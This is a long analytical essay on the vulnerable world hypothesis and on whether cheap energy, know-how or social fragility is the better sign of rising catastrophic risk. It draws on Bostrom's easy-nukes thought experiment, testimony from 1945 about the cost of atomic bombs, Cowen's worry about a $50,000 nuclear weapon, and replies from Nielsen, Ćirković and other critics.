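# Cheap destructive technology and the survival of civilisation: is the cost of energy the right thing to watch?

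## The question and its terms

Since 1945 some physicists, philosophers and economists have argued that civilisation could not survive if the cost of destroying a city fell far enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the fullest version of this argument in 2019. Under his vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. The economist Tyler Cowen similarly worries that cheap energy will one day bring the price of a nuclear weapon down to $50,000. At present, developing one from scratch costs a country billions of dollars, and only states have done it. Would civilisation survive if the price fell to roughly that of a new car, and what would have to change for it to fall that far?

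People who share the fear disagree about what would have to change, so they watch different things. Cowen watches the price of energy, reasoning that destruction takes energy and so becomes cheaper when energy does. Some writers would instead watch intelligence and knowledge, since a weapon may be hard to make mainly because few people know how. Another option is to track the full cost of destructive capability, which includes more than energy and know-how. Others look at how fragile society is, because they think this determines how large a blow would bring it down.

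The choice of what to watch affects which countries seem dangerous. If electricity cost almost nothing in a country where inspectors accounted for every gram of uranium, someone who watches energy prices should be alarmed, while someone who watches the full cost of a bomb could reasonably be unworried.

### Capability, motive and cost

In this report, destructive capability means an actor's practical ability to cause a stated amount of harm, including obtaining and delivering the means to do so. The amount matters because a weapon can be cost-effective at one scale and absurd at another. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, told American senators in December 1945 that nobody who wanted to knock out three houses would use an atomic bomb (testimony reprinted by the bookseller Ptak, 2019).

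Motive is a separate matter. In a House of Lords debate in November 1945, the lawyer Viscount Maugham observed that nobody makes a bomb by mistake (Hansard, 1945). He added that dictators like Hitler had been appearing since long before the Christian era and would probably keep appearing, including in countries that then looked peaceful. He was in effect treating bad motives as constant and capability as variable. Much of the later argument makes the same assumption, though it is possible to investigate how many people would use a cheap weapon.

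The cost of a weapon depends on what the buyer already has. The American bomb project cost $2 billion and the United States dropped two bombs, which suggests $1 billion each. Oppenheimer (1946), in *Atomic Weapons*, a talk given in November 1945, said this estimate was too high by something like a factor of a thousand for any serious programme of atomic armament. That puts a bomb at about $1 million in the money of the day for a buyer who already has the factories and trained staff. A buyer starting with nothing would probably pay much closer to $2 billion for the first bomb.

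A small group starts with nothing, so a "$50,000 nuclear weapon" is frightening in the way Cowen intends only if $50,000 is close to the full cost of destructive capability. That cost includes everything the group must spend or risk: materials, equipment, skill, delivery, concealment and the chance of being caught first. The low cost of making one more bomb on a government production line would be very weak evidence of what a private person could do, unless someone were selling such bombs.

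The cost of a weapon also depends on who is building it. A state can tax, conscript and build in the open, and it can usually absorb a failed attempt. A small group has to do most of its work in secret, with people it can trust. An individual has only their own skill and what they can buy. A weapon that a poor country can afford may therefore be out of reach for a rich criminal.

### Three sizes of disaster

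Writers on this subject use the terms devastation, collapse and extinction rather loosely. Devastation is loss of life or wealth that wrecks much of the world but leaves its institutions working to some degree. Collapse is the failure of the institutions themselves, which the survivors may or may not rebuild. Extinction is the death of everyone. In the same Lords debate, the philosopher Bertrand Russell described two of these outcomes within a few minutes. He first said that man would "drop out" if he failed to solve the problem of war, which implies extinction, but a little later he described a collapse, in which a few people remained in outlying districts, too unscientific to make bombs.

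The loss of one city is none of these things, and Japan recovered after losing two. An argument that a cheap bomb could end civilisation therefore needs a further step, such as many attackers, attacks that continue for years, or a war that starts when a government blames the wrong country.

### Energy, yield and fissile material

The joule is the standard unit of energy, and lifting an apple by a metre takes about one. A kilowatt-hour, the unit on an electricity bill, is 3.6 million joules. Explosions are usually measured by the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. A kiloton, or a thousand tons of TNT, is about 4.2 trillion joules or 1.16 million kilowatt-hours. McMaster University's *Volumes of The Collected Papers of Bertrand Russell* puts the Hiroshima bomb at 15 to 20 kilotons. That is 17 to 23 million kilowatt-hours, or very roughly the electricity two thousand American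 homes use in a year.

These numbers are an imperfect guide to both what a weapon costs to make and how much damage it does. The energy that a nuclear weapon releases was already in the atomic nuclei, so its maker doesn't pay for that energy, but does pay for the plant that turns ore into usable material and for the power to run it. Damage also isn't proportional to energy. The U.S. Naval Institute relayed an estimate by the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the official wartime study of air attack, that about 2,700 tons of ordinary bombs in 270 aircraft loads would have matched the results at Nagasaki, whereas the Nagasaki bomb released energy equal to about 20,000 tons of TNT. Scattered bombs waste less energy because a single explosion spends much of its force on ground it has already flattened.

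A nuclear bomb needs *fissile material*, either enriched uranium or plutonium, whose nuclei split in a chain reaction fast enough to explode. Natural uranium consists almost entirely of an isotope (a variant of the element with its own atomic weight) that cannot sustain this reaction. Enrichment is the industrial process of raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that can. Plutonium is made in reactors that run on uranium. Producing either material has been the hardest part of making a bomb.

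This barrier does not stop everyone equally. In *Atomic Explosives*, Oppenheimer (1946) explained that natural uranium could run a power plant but that he did not think anyone could make a bomb from it. He was also fairly confident that partly enriched uranium would make too poor an explosive to be worth the effort. He thought such differences might keep "a group of individuals" from turning industrial material into weapons if the law took proper account of them. But they would do so little to deter a nation already working with atomic energy that he considered relying on them a dangerous illusion. His distinction still holds up well, and it is a reason to distrust any statement about how hard a bomb is to make that leaves out who is making it.

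### The idea before Bostrom

Russell's speech of 28 November 1945 is the usual starting point. He was certain that the bomb would soon become "both much more destructive and very much cheaper to produce". He also expected physicists to find a way to use an atomic bomb to set off hydrogen fusion, which would release far more energy, and they did so seven years later. He said all this would happen if scientific civilisation continued, so he asked whether a scientific society could survive or must destroy itself. The editors of LessWrong, an online forum, call the speech arguably an early expression of Bostrom's hypothesis. They grant that Russell was talking about nuclear war, and cite the philosopher Toby Ord's explanation that nuclear energy was then the only known technology that could cause such a catastrophe.

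The resemblance is limited, though, because Russell saw the danger as coming from governments. He wanted to abolish war through an international body that was strong enough to fight a great power and held the only atomic weapons. He did not discuss private individuals with bombs, and cheapness mattered in his speech because it would let more nations afford to arm. The peer who spoke just before him had drawn the link to energy more directly. He expected industry to adopt atomic power within some years and thought that converting it to military use would then take little effort. He concluded that small countries with adequate industry would be nearly equal to great ones.

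When a Senate committee asked Oppenheimer to expand on his remark that atomic weapons were cheap, he started from a figure of $10 for each pound of explosive delivered on the enemy during the war, which he called possibly unreliable but "surely not a crazy one". He took 10,000 tons of TNT as a conservative equivalent for one atomic bomb. Delivering that much TNT, or 20 million pounds, would cost $200 million, far more than a bomb and the equipment to deliver it. Ptak records that Oppenheimer put the saving at a factor of more than 100 for equal tonnage and between 10 and 100 for equal area destroyed.

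The bombing survey's estimate allows a rough check of his range. At $10 a pound, delivering the 2,700 tons of ordinary bombs needed to match Nagasaki would have cost about $54 million. That is some fifty times his implied price of $1 million for an atomic bomb, a ratio well within his range. The comparison slightly overstates the atomic bomb's cost advantage, because the $1 million leaves out the cost of flying it to its target.

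Philip Morrison, a Los Alamos physicist who had helped to assemble the bombs on the Pacific island of Tinian, described the same saving in terms of people. Morrison (1945), in *Atomic Energy*, told the committee that the island had several hundred B-29 bombers costing a million dollars each, tens of thousands of specialists to keep them flying, and tankers bringing in thousands of tons of aviation fuel. The atomic strike took about 25 people from Los Alamos, a few huts and one barricaded building, and a single plane with a single bomb did the work of a thousand planes. He said that even the United States did not have enough people to prepare a thousand Tinians for ordinary bombing. But his 25 specialists relied on the whole bomb project and on a runway that others had built, so the saving was real only for a country that had already paid for both.

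These arguments reached the public in *One World or None*, a 1946 collection by 17 scientists, generals and commentators. According to *World War III Preview*, Time's review of the book, General Henry Arnold, who had commanded the American air forces in the war, estimated that B-29s with atomic bombs could have done all their damage to Japan in a single day, and that the bombs would have cost $200 million. Oppenheimer estimated that the same sum would buy only enough ordinary explosive to match one atomic bomb. Arnold concluded that destruction from the air had become "too cheap and easy", and that civilisation now depended on the good sense of whoever controlled air power.

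The physicist Edward Condon came closest to the modern worry. In the same book, he pointed out that a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT could fit under the counter of a candy store, and he thought that guarding against such bombs would turn the United States into a tighter police state than any in history. But the saboteurs he imagined worked for an enemy government, which had presumably paid for the bomb. Two other contributors, Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, judged that almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years.

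Commentators in this period judged the bomb's cost against a national budget. The magazine Time compared the $2 billion project to about two weeks of American spending on the war and concluded that economics would not confine the bomb to the top powers. Oppenheimer told the senators, as Time reported, that atomic weapons would be "very cheap" in ten or twenty years. Eighty years later, nine states have them and no private group is known to have built one. That record shows that a weapon can be cheap for a country without being cheap for anyone else, but it does not quite refute Oppenheimer, who was talking about what nations could afford.

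Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, extended the concern from nations to individuals. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, he argued that cost, complexity and scarce materials had kept the worst weapons of the twentieth century in the hands of large governments, but would not limit genetic engineering, nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the scale of molecules) and robotics in the same way. Someone with the right knowledge might need little else, so in his view money and uranium were no longer the things to watch. He gave the example of the novel *The White Plague*, in which an embittered scientist makes a virus that could wipe out humanity.

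John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who write on technology and society, replied that Joy had tunnel vision and had left out the social forces that shape how people use technology. In 2008 *Wired* itself reported that the three technologies had not reached the level his scenario required. The delay is evidence against predictions that the danger would come early, but it matters less to his reasoning about cost, which concerns what happens once the technologies arrive.

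### Two meanings of "fragile world"

In a 2020 paper, David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, gave the name *fragile world hypothesis* to the claim that growing technological complexity makes society fragile enough for a shock to bring total collapse. *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, quotes his wording that the possibility of such a shock "approaches certainty" if technological development continues indefinitely. The entry also includes a note that the idea should not be confused with the vulnerable world hypothesis. People sometimes use "fragile world" more loosely, to mean the fear of cheap weapons.

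The two ideas are easy to confuse because Bostrom and Manheim both begin with advancing technology and end in ruin. Cheap weapons make an attack easier to carry out, but someone still has to want to carry it out. Manheim describes civilisation itself becoming more fragile, and the shock that brings it down could be an accident or a natural disaster. The EA Forum entry links his idea to the "global polycrisis", in which crises in several worldwide systems become entangled and do more harm together than they would separately.

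The two dangers can also combine, since an attacker needs less destructive capability against a more fragile society. But the claims about them are separate, and evidence for one may not support the other. If uranium stayed scarce and bombs stayed expensive for the next thousand years, the fear of a $50,000 nuclear weapon would prove groundless, but Manheim's hypothesis could still be true.

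## Bostrom's argument from easy nukes to a vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to pulling balls out of an urn. Each ball is an idea, discovery or technology, and nobody can put one back because inventions can't be undone. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixture of good and bad. Nobody has yet pulled out a *black ball*, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, because he sees little sign that humanity has been careful about what it invents.

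Bostrom cannot find a civilisation that its own inventions destroyed, although other people's inventions have destroyed some peoples. He mentions the technology that carried European power across the oceans to the Americas and Australia. He uses the word "technology" broadly, to include scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies, so more kinds of invention could be black balls in his urn than his examples of bombs and germs suggest.

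### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech by Lord Rutherford, the leading figure in nuclear physics, who had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". This annoyed Szilard so much that he went for a walk, and on the walk he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb needs fissile material. Bostrom changes that one fact. In his version, Szilard realises that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. (In reality no arrangement of these things would do it.)

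Szilard would see at once that he had to keep the discovery secret. Other physicists were likely to have the same idea, so he would need to persuade them not to publish. Few would agree without a reason, but giving one would reveal the discovery to more people. The real Szilard faced a milder form of this problem. He persuaded several colleagues not to publish their work on fission, though others refused because they wanted to publish or thought openness sacred. In the imagined history, delaying publication would not be enough, because physics would soon advance to the point where any inventive science student could make the discovery.

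Szilard might then get Albert Einstein to help him warn President Roosevelt, as he did in real life. The government could ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, but it would have to close university departments, dismiss many physicists, and win support for the ban without explaining the reason for it. The dismissed physicists would have free time and a strong hint that their subject contained something terrible. Bostrom expects some of them to work out the secret and tell colleagues to impress them, and an opponent of the ban to publish it in protest. Spies and careless employees would spread it further. Even if no American revealed it, physicists abroad would discover it themselves.

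When many people can each reveal a secret on their own, the chance that somebody will do so approaches certainty as their number grows. If 500 physicists know the secret and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. Bostrom points to a case in the late 1970s, when the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, thought that secrecy was helping the nuclear establishment to carry on as usual.

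The government could try to remove the materials instead. It could hardly get rid of all metal. Police could confiscate batteries and window panes, but pieces of glass would remain for a long time, and some people would hide their batteries first. Bostrom thinks the public would accept measures like these only after bombs had destroyed a few cities. By then, extortionists, people with grudges and people who were merely curious would be making their own bombs.

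The remaining option is to watch everyone, with large rewards for informers, frequent police raids on homes, and possibly execution on the spot for anyone who possessed forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version, although many cities would be ruined or empty and nobody would use electricity or glass. In his pessimistic version, law and order would break down and factions would fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody could build another bomb. People would still remember how, so the danger would return as soon as they could make glass and electricity again.

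Surveillance fails in this story largely because it comes too late. Bostrom believes a much more thorough system, built in advance, could contain many such technologies. He is less hopeful about deterrence, because some attackers would not mind dying or going to prison, so even certain punishment would not stop them.

Bostrom's Szilard story is persuasive about what would happen if nuclear weapons were this easy to make. But it removes every obstacle at once. Anyone can get the materials, nobody needs practice, and the work is over before an inspector could notice it. The story would be a poor guide to a technology that made fissile material cheap but still required skilled staff and a large building.

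### What the hypothesis claims

In Bostrom's formal version, continued technological development will at some point bring "a set of capabilities" that make devastation "extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". The *semi-anarchic default condition* is his name for the way the world is now, and he defines it by three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even by doing something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
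- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve problems that require all states to cooperate, particularly when their vital security interests are involved.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the *apocalyptic residual*.

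Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of a government above states. Bostrom adds that states have incomplete control over their own people. Even well-run countries fail to prevent some murders, which civilisation can tolerate as long as each murderer kills only a few people.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. That share of the population, about 1.2 billion people today, is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

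Bostrom sets his threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would be bad enough to justify drastic remedies. He supposes that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. His hypothesis could therefore be true even if civilisation never collapsed, since a world that lost 15 per cent of its people might keep most of its institutions. It also sets no time limit, so a capability that arrived in a thousand years would make it true but would matter little to anyone deciding what to watch this decade.

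### The argument in steps

Bostrom does not number his premises, but his argument about cheap weapons comes to roughly this:

1. If technological development continues, people will at some point discover a new means of mass destruction.
2. Individuals or small groups will find it easy to obtain and use.
3. Each use will do so much harm that the likely number of uses adds up to devastation.
4. Some of the people who are able to use it will choose to, even at high cost to themselves.
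5. Governments will be unable to stop nearly all of them in advance.
6. So continued development will make devastation extremely likely, unless prevention becomes far stronger.

Once the technology exists, Bostrom's argument works only if the technology is easy to get or make, it can do enough harm to threaten civilisation, some people would use it to cause mass destruction (the "apocalyptic residual"), and society can't reliably stop them. Kitchen knives are easy to get and some people murder with them, but each attack does too little harm to threaten civilisation. Hydrogen bombs do enough harm, but only a few states can make them.

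The expected death toll is roughly the product of the four conditions: the number of people able to attack, the share who are willing, the share whom nobody stops, and the deaths per attack. Bostrom doesn't give this formula, but he thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment. If all 8 billion people could make the weapon, one in a million would mean 8,000 attackers. If governments stopped none of them, each would have to kill 150,000 people on average for the total to reach 1.2 billion. If only one person in a hundred had the necessary skill, there would be 80 attackers, and each would have to kill 15 million, more people than live in all but the very largest cities. The economic threshold might be easier to reach, since people would flee the cities long before deaths reached 1.2 billion.

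This sum is right only if ability and motive are unrelated, and they may not be. If people who want to kill at random tend to be bad at long technical projects, fewer people will have both the ability and the motive than the sum implies. Bostrom allows for this by referring to the overlap between the residual and the people the technology empowers, but he doesn't estimate its size.

His case for the residual is close to a statistical one. There is some small chance that hatred, revenge, delusion, extortion or curiosity would move a randomly chosen person to destroy a city if they easily could, so in a large enough population somebody will. He adds that the first attack would give everyone the idea. The attackers would not need to coordinate or even know of one another.

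Several of these people do not fit his definition very well. An extortionist, for example, wants money, and presumably needs civilisation to survive in order to spend it. In the easy-nukes story, the damage comes from hundreds of people who would each destroy a city, and few of them need to want civilisation to end. This makes the fourth premise easier to accept than the phrase "apocalyptic residual" suggests. It also means that deterrence could work on more of them, because someone who hopes to collect a ransom has a reason to fear the police.

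The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply written for the same journal, objects that Bostrom pays little attention to who is in the residual. Its membership can change, and Ćirković wants to know what experiences put people in it. He proposes that living under totalitarian rule is an important one. Surveillance meant to stop apocalyptic attackers might then reduce the number who succeed but increase the number who try. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who suffers in China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence about real attackers, but the possibility matters because a government could not then strengthen prevention and assume that the residual would stay the same size.

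The first premise, that someone will discover such a technology, gets no support at all from the thought experiment, which simply assumes the discovery.

### How ease trades against destructiveness

A weapon can be dangerous to civilisation because it is extremely easy to use or because each use is extremely destructive. According to Bostrom, the more harm a single incident does, the less easy it needs to be to cause one for the world to count as vulnerable.

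Bostrom illustrates this with three imaginary cases. In "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, and the world is clearly vulnerable. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people must work for a year to produce one bulky device of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks this world might not quite count as vulnerable, because the great majority of cities could escape, although the threat from a rich terrorist organisation would grow a great deal. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same effort produces a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. This world does count as vulnerable, because only one group has to succeed, and Bostrom expects that one would within a few years.

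The last two cases differ in how many successful attacks it takes to reach the threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. A weapon that kills 100,000 people would have to succeed 12,000 times, one that kills 10 million would have to succeed 120 times, and one that kills more than 1.2 billion would have to succeed once. Needing a team of five to work for a year would seriously hinder someone planning 12,000 attacks, but would hardly hinder someone planning one.

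The same relationship explains why Bostrom thinks that halving the residual, the number of people who want to destroy cities, would more plausibly reduce the risk from weapons of this kind by 5 or 10 per cent than by half. Nobody knows how destructive a future weapon would be, or therefore how many attackers a catastrophe would require, and he treats each factor of ten as about equally likely. His range runs from a weapon that lets an ordinary person kill a million people to one that lets them kill everyone, which is about four factors of ten. Halving the residual covers only about 0.3 of one factor of ten (the base-10 logarithm of 2), so it would prevent the catastrophe in about 0.3 out of 4 cases, or 7.5 per cent.

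This reasoning also applies to cost. If a weapon's price doubled and half as many people could afford it, then on the same assumptions the risk would fall by the same few per cent. The price would have to change by many factors of ten to matter. The American bomb project cost $2 billion, which is 40,000 times Cowen's $50,000.

In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter version of the 2019 article that the magazine *Aeon* published in 2021, Bostrom and van der Merwe give a simpler reason why halving the residual would not halve the risk. In many cases, they write, a single person could devastate civilisation, so the residual would have to shrink almost to nothing. That holds for a pathogen that kills billions, but not for easy nukes as the 2019 article describes them, where one person would find it very hard to build hundreds of bombs and carry them to hundreds of cities without getting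 caught.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Easy nukes are what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the residual, the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, will probably bring about devastation. Cowen's worry about a $50,000 bomb is of this type. Bostrom describes three other types, and none of them depends on whether an individual can afford a weapon.

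In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors already have the means to devastate civilisation and acquire a strong incentive to use them. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers could have struck back after a nuclear attack, partly because their missile submarines were so hard to find. If some new technology had made submarines easy to track, and missile launches had been very hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have survived more or less unharmed, or might have believed that it would. Each side would then have feared that the other was about to strike. The danger would be just as great if each bomb cost billions of dollars. Russell's fear of governments in 1945 mostly concerns this type of vulnerability.

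In a Type-2b vulnerability, a very large number of people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons, such as driving or using electricity, and the damage adds up. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming", in which the climate is so sensitive that emissions raise temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. He notes that more abundant and cheaper fossil fuels would have made the problem worse. Cheap energy could therefore be ruinous without anyone building a weapon, which is a different danger from the one Cowen describes.

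In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology devastates civilisation by accident. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Oppenheimer ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not. In 1954 American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. If the atmosphere had been flammable, and the earlier calculation had contained a mistake as easy to make as that one, the first nuclear test would have ended life on Earth in 1945.

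Bostrom is not entirely satisfied with this example. If the scientists had known of a 1 per cent chance of disaster, they might have gone ahead anyway for fear of a German bomb, and the problem would then have been rivalry between states. His clearer example is a physics experiment that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Analysts consider the chance of this negligible, but their analysis could also contain a mistake. Bostrom treats accidents as the limiting case of Type-1, in which catastrophe requires no ill-intentioned people. The Aeon essay does not cover accidents.

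Any one of the four would be enough to make the hypothesis true. So proving that nuclear weapons will always be expensive would do very little to settle whether the world is vulnerable, although it would answer Cowen.

### Whether evidence could settle it

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, and says his main contribution is a set of concepts that help people see possibilities they might otherwise miss. But he thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. That is a fairly strong claim, because it puts most of the burden of proof on people who think the world will cope.

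In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) does not think that anyone can test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual way. The nearest thing to a test would be for someone to invent what he calls a *recipe for ruin*, a simple, cheap and nearly ungovernable procedure that causes catastrophic harm. That would refute the opposite view, that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear, but it would not prove Bostrom right, since one disaster does not show that disaster was close to inevitable. The hypothesis concerns all the technologies that people might ever develop, which nobody can search through. It also concerns combinations of technologies, because how destructive something is depends on its surroundings. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes.

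The good record so far does not settle the matter either. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an EA Forum essay that defends open-ended technological progress, concedes that statistics cannot decide the question until someone draws a black ball or the urn is empty. The essay suggests a ratio of at most about one black ball for every 500 million white ones. If the ratio were that high and draws were independent, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one black ball in the next 500 million draws. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if black balls are far too rare to show up in the record.

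Evidence can still make the hypothesis more or less plausible. Nielsen points out that fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics would all have been hard to predict before people understood the relevant science. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer in the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry and said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Expert confidence that something cannot happen is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Expert alarm calls for the same caution, since Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and this did not happen.

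Data on trends would be more useful than anecdotes. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, objects to claims that guns, germs, planes, computer hacking and other means are letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage, because nobody has produced a data series showing such a trend for any of them. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but Bostrom does not claim this in his article. A flat trend would be mildly reassuring about Type-1 dangers, but it would not rule out a sudden jump like the one in the easy-nukes story, where there is no gradual warning before Szilard's walk.

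### The argument from survival

Some people reason that if ruin were easy, it would already have happened and nobody would be here to discuss it. Nielsen compares this to an argument about Ice-9, a fictional form of water in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes all the ordinary water it touches. Water molecules have been colliding on Earth for billions of years, so if they could easily form Ice-9, they would have done so by now.

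Nielsen thinks this is reasonable up to a point. But the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of molecules, so billions of years of random motion have tried only an infinitesimal fraction of them. Someone who understood water well would work out where a dangerous arrangement was likely to be and look there. Nielsen does not suggest that anyone is likely to find Ice-9 or an easy nuclear weapon this way, but he argues that dangerous new weapons usually come from understanding, which directs the search, rather than from chance.

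The atomic bomb is a good example of what he means. As far as anyone knows, nothing like it occurred naturally in the Earth's history, yet physicists built one twelve years after Szilard's walk. Survival before 1933 was no evidence that a bomb was impossible. Past survival is weak evidence against anything that requires an idea nobody has had yet, but good evidence against disasters that nature or careless people would have set off many times over. Those disasters may include the literal version of easy nukes, since people have kept glass, metal and batteries in the same room for two centuries.

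Nielsen also imagines a planet where the argument would mislead its inhabitants. The atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and the ground is covered in grains of magnesium with a thin inert coating. Nobody there has ever seen a fire. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release oxygen, so once someone learned enough chemistry to start a fire, it might spread across the whole planet. Nielsen says he has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example is coherent. The planet's inhabitants could have pointed to a perfect safety record until the first fire.

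### Inventions are not independent draws

Several critics object to the urn model itself. In its simplest version, each ball's colour is unpredictable and unrelated to the balls drawn before it. But real inventions depend on one another, and one can make another harmless. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* gives the example of a dangerous pathogen in a world that already has cheap vaccines that work against it. The pathogen is then never a black ball, and even if the vaccine comes soon afterwards, the world is vulnerable only for a while. The essay concludes that more inventors, working faster, could make the world safer by producing such defences sooner.

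That conclusion holds only if every black ball has an antidote and a world with all possible technologies is safe. The essay supports the first assumption by pointing to the number of white balls, but having many useful inventions does not guarantee that one of them will stop a given weapon. Bostrom suspects that no technology can fully protect against nuclear weapons. Links between inventions can also increase the danger. The essay itself mentions that research into cheaper vaccine production might make pathogens easier to produce.

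Bostrom had already accepted much of this. He says that some vulnerabilities close again when a defence becomes affordable. He also suggests giving the balls in the urn different textures, so that people get clues about a ball's colour before they draw it, and tying some together with elastic, so that drawing one pulls others along. The formal hypothesis does not mention an urn, so it does not depend on the metaphor.

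The objection applies more strongly to Bostrom's remark that if the urn contains a black ball, continued research will eventually reach it. This is true if people empty the urn, or if the risk stays roughly constant. At a steady chance of one in a thousand per year, a catastrophe within a thousand years is about 63 per cent likely, and given enough time it is practically certain. But if better defences halved that annual chance every century, the total risk over all future time would be only about 13 per cent. Such a world could keep inventing forever and would probably never be devastated. Whether the annual risk is falling, and how fast, depends on real technologies and can't be worked out from the urn metaphor.

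Ćirković goes further and says people could look inside the urn. He thinks people can always map technology, unlike abstract science or art, because engineers build each device out of established or neighbouring ones. A good car mechanic cannot describe every part of a car but knows which groups of parts do what and which are likely to fail. He argues that researchers could likewise draw a tree of possible technologies and mark the dangerous branches before anyone reached them. He admits that a critic might call this hopelessly complex, since an unpredicted technology probably has only a weak connection to what people already know.

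The events of 1933 give some support to both sides. Rutherford knew as much as anyone about the branch of physics that led to the bomb, and he called the idea of getting power from atoms moonshine. But Ćirković points out that Szilard was drawing on H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which predicted nuclear war.

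## The case that cheap energy is the danger, and its test

If people could mark the dangerous branches of technology in advance, as Ćirković hopes, Cowen would mark cheap energy. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked about his view that civilisation has roughly 800 years left, Cowen said he worried about energy becoming "too cheap", because people could then destroy things easily and at very low cost. He asked what the world would look like if destroying a city with a nuclear weapon cost $50,000. He wasn't sure, and thought such a world might be more stable than people expect, but he was "greatly worried" and could readily imagine it falling apart.

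Cowen thinks the chance that everyone dies is quite low. He expects a chaotic world with far fewer people, something like the medieval Balkans, and called this quite a high risk and probably the default outcome, with or without AI. Earlier in the interview, he said that medieval Iceland and Ireland had fairly stable forms of anarchy, partly because their weapons were ineffective. A cheap nuclear bomb would remove that source of stability.

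AI matters to this argument partly because it could bring cheap energy sooner. Patel suggested that intelligence would then be the real cause of the cheap bomb. Cowen did not dispute this, but he thought it was far too late to turn back from intelligence. He also thought cheap energy would be very hard to control, which is one reason he wants relatively benevolent countries to stay dominant.

Cowen's guess about the date is older than this argument and was based on the risk of war. In *Tyler Cowen*, an episode recorded in 2020, Patel asked him about an estimate of 700 or 800 more years that he had once given in a lecture. Cowen called it semi-joking but also semi-serious. He argued that the chance of a major war in any one year is small, but that given enough years there will be one. He thought the likely causes were an eccentric general, an insane president or a false alarm about incoming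 missiles. He also brought up the $50,000 bomb as a challenge to people who think war is dying out, but he did not connect it with the price of energy.

If the average wait for such a war were 750 years and the risk stayed constant, the chance would be about 0.13 per cent a year, or one in eight per century. But in *Tyler Cowen*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Cowen called 700 or 800 years a generous estimate and said the chance presumably rises as weapons of mass destruction get cheaper. Earlier, in Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he had said more vaguely that he expected humanity to last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. These are impressions of how long humanity can avoid catastrophe, and they add no evidence that energy is the thing to watch.

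### Why energy might matter most

Cowen does not explain how cheap energy would lead to cheap bombs, but there is a reasonable argument that it would. Knocking down a building or melting steel takes a minimum amount of energy, set by physics, that better techniques cannot reduce. Someone who can afford only a little energy can therefore do only a little damage of this kind, unless they find a store of energy to release. When energy gets cheaper, everyone can afford to do more damage.

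Energy also goes into making almost everything else an attacker might need. Aluminium, for example, was a precious metal in the 1850s. It became an ordinary one after 1886, when inventors found a way to extract it with a large electric current. Using their process on a large scale required cheap electricity.

Uranium enrichment might follow a similar course. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, engineers demonstrated the gas centrifuge, which separates isotopes by spinning uranium gas very fast, in the 1940s but shelved it in favour of gaseous diffusion, a simpler method that uses about fifty times as much electricity. If electricity cost almost nothing, a group that lacked the skill for the efficient method might be able to afford a wasteful one. Cheap energy could therefore partly make up for a lack of skill, which is probably the best reason to watch energy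 prices.

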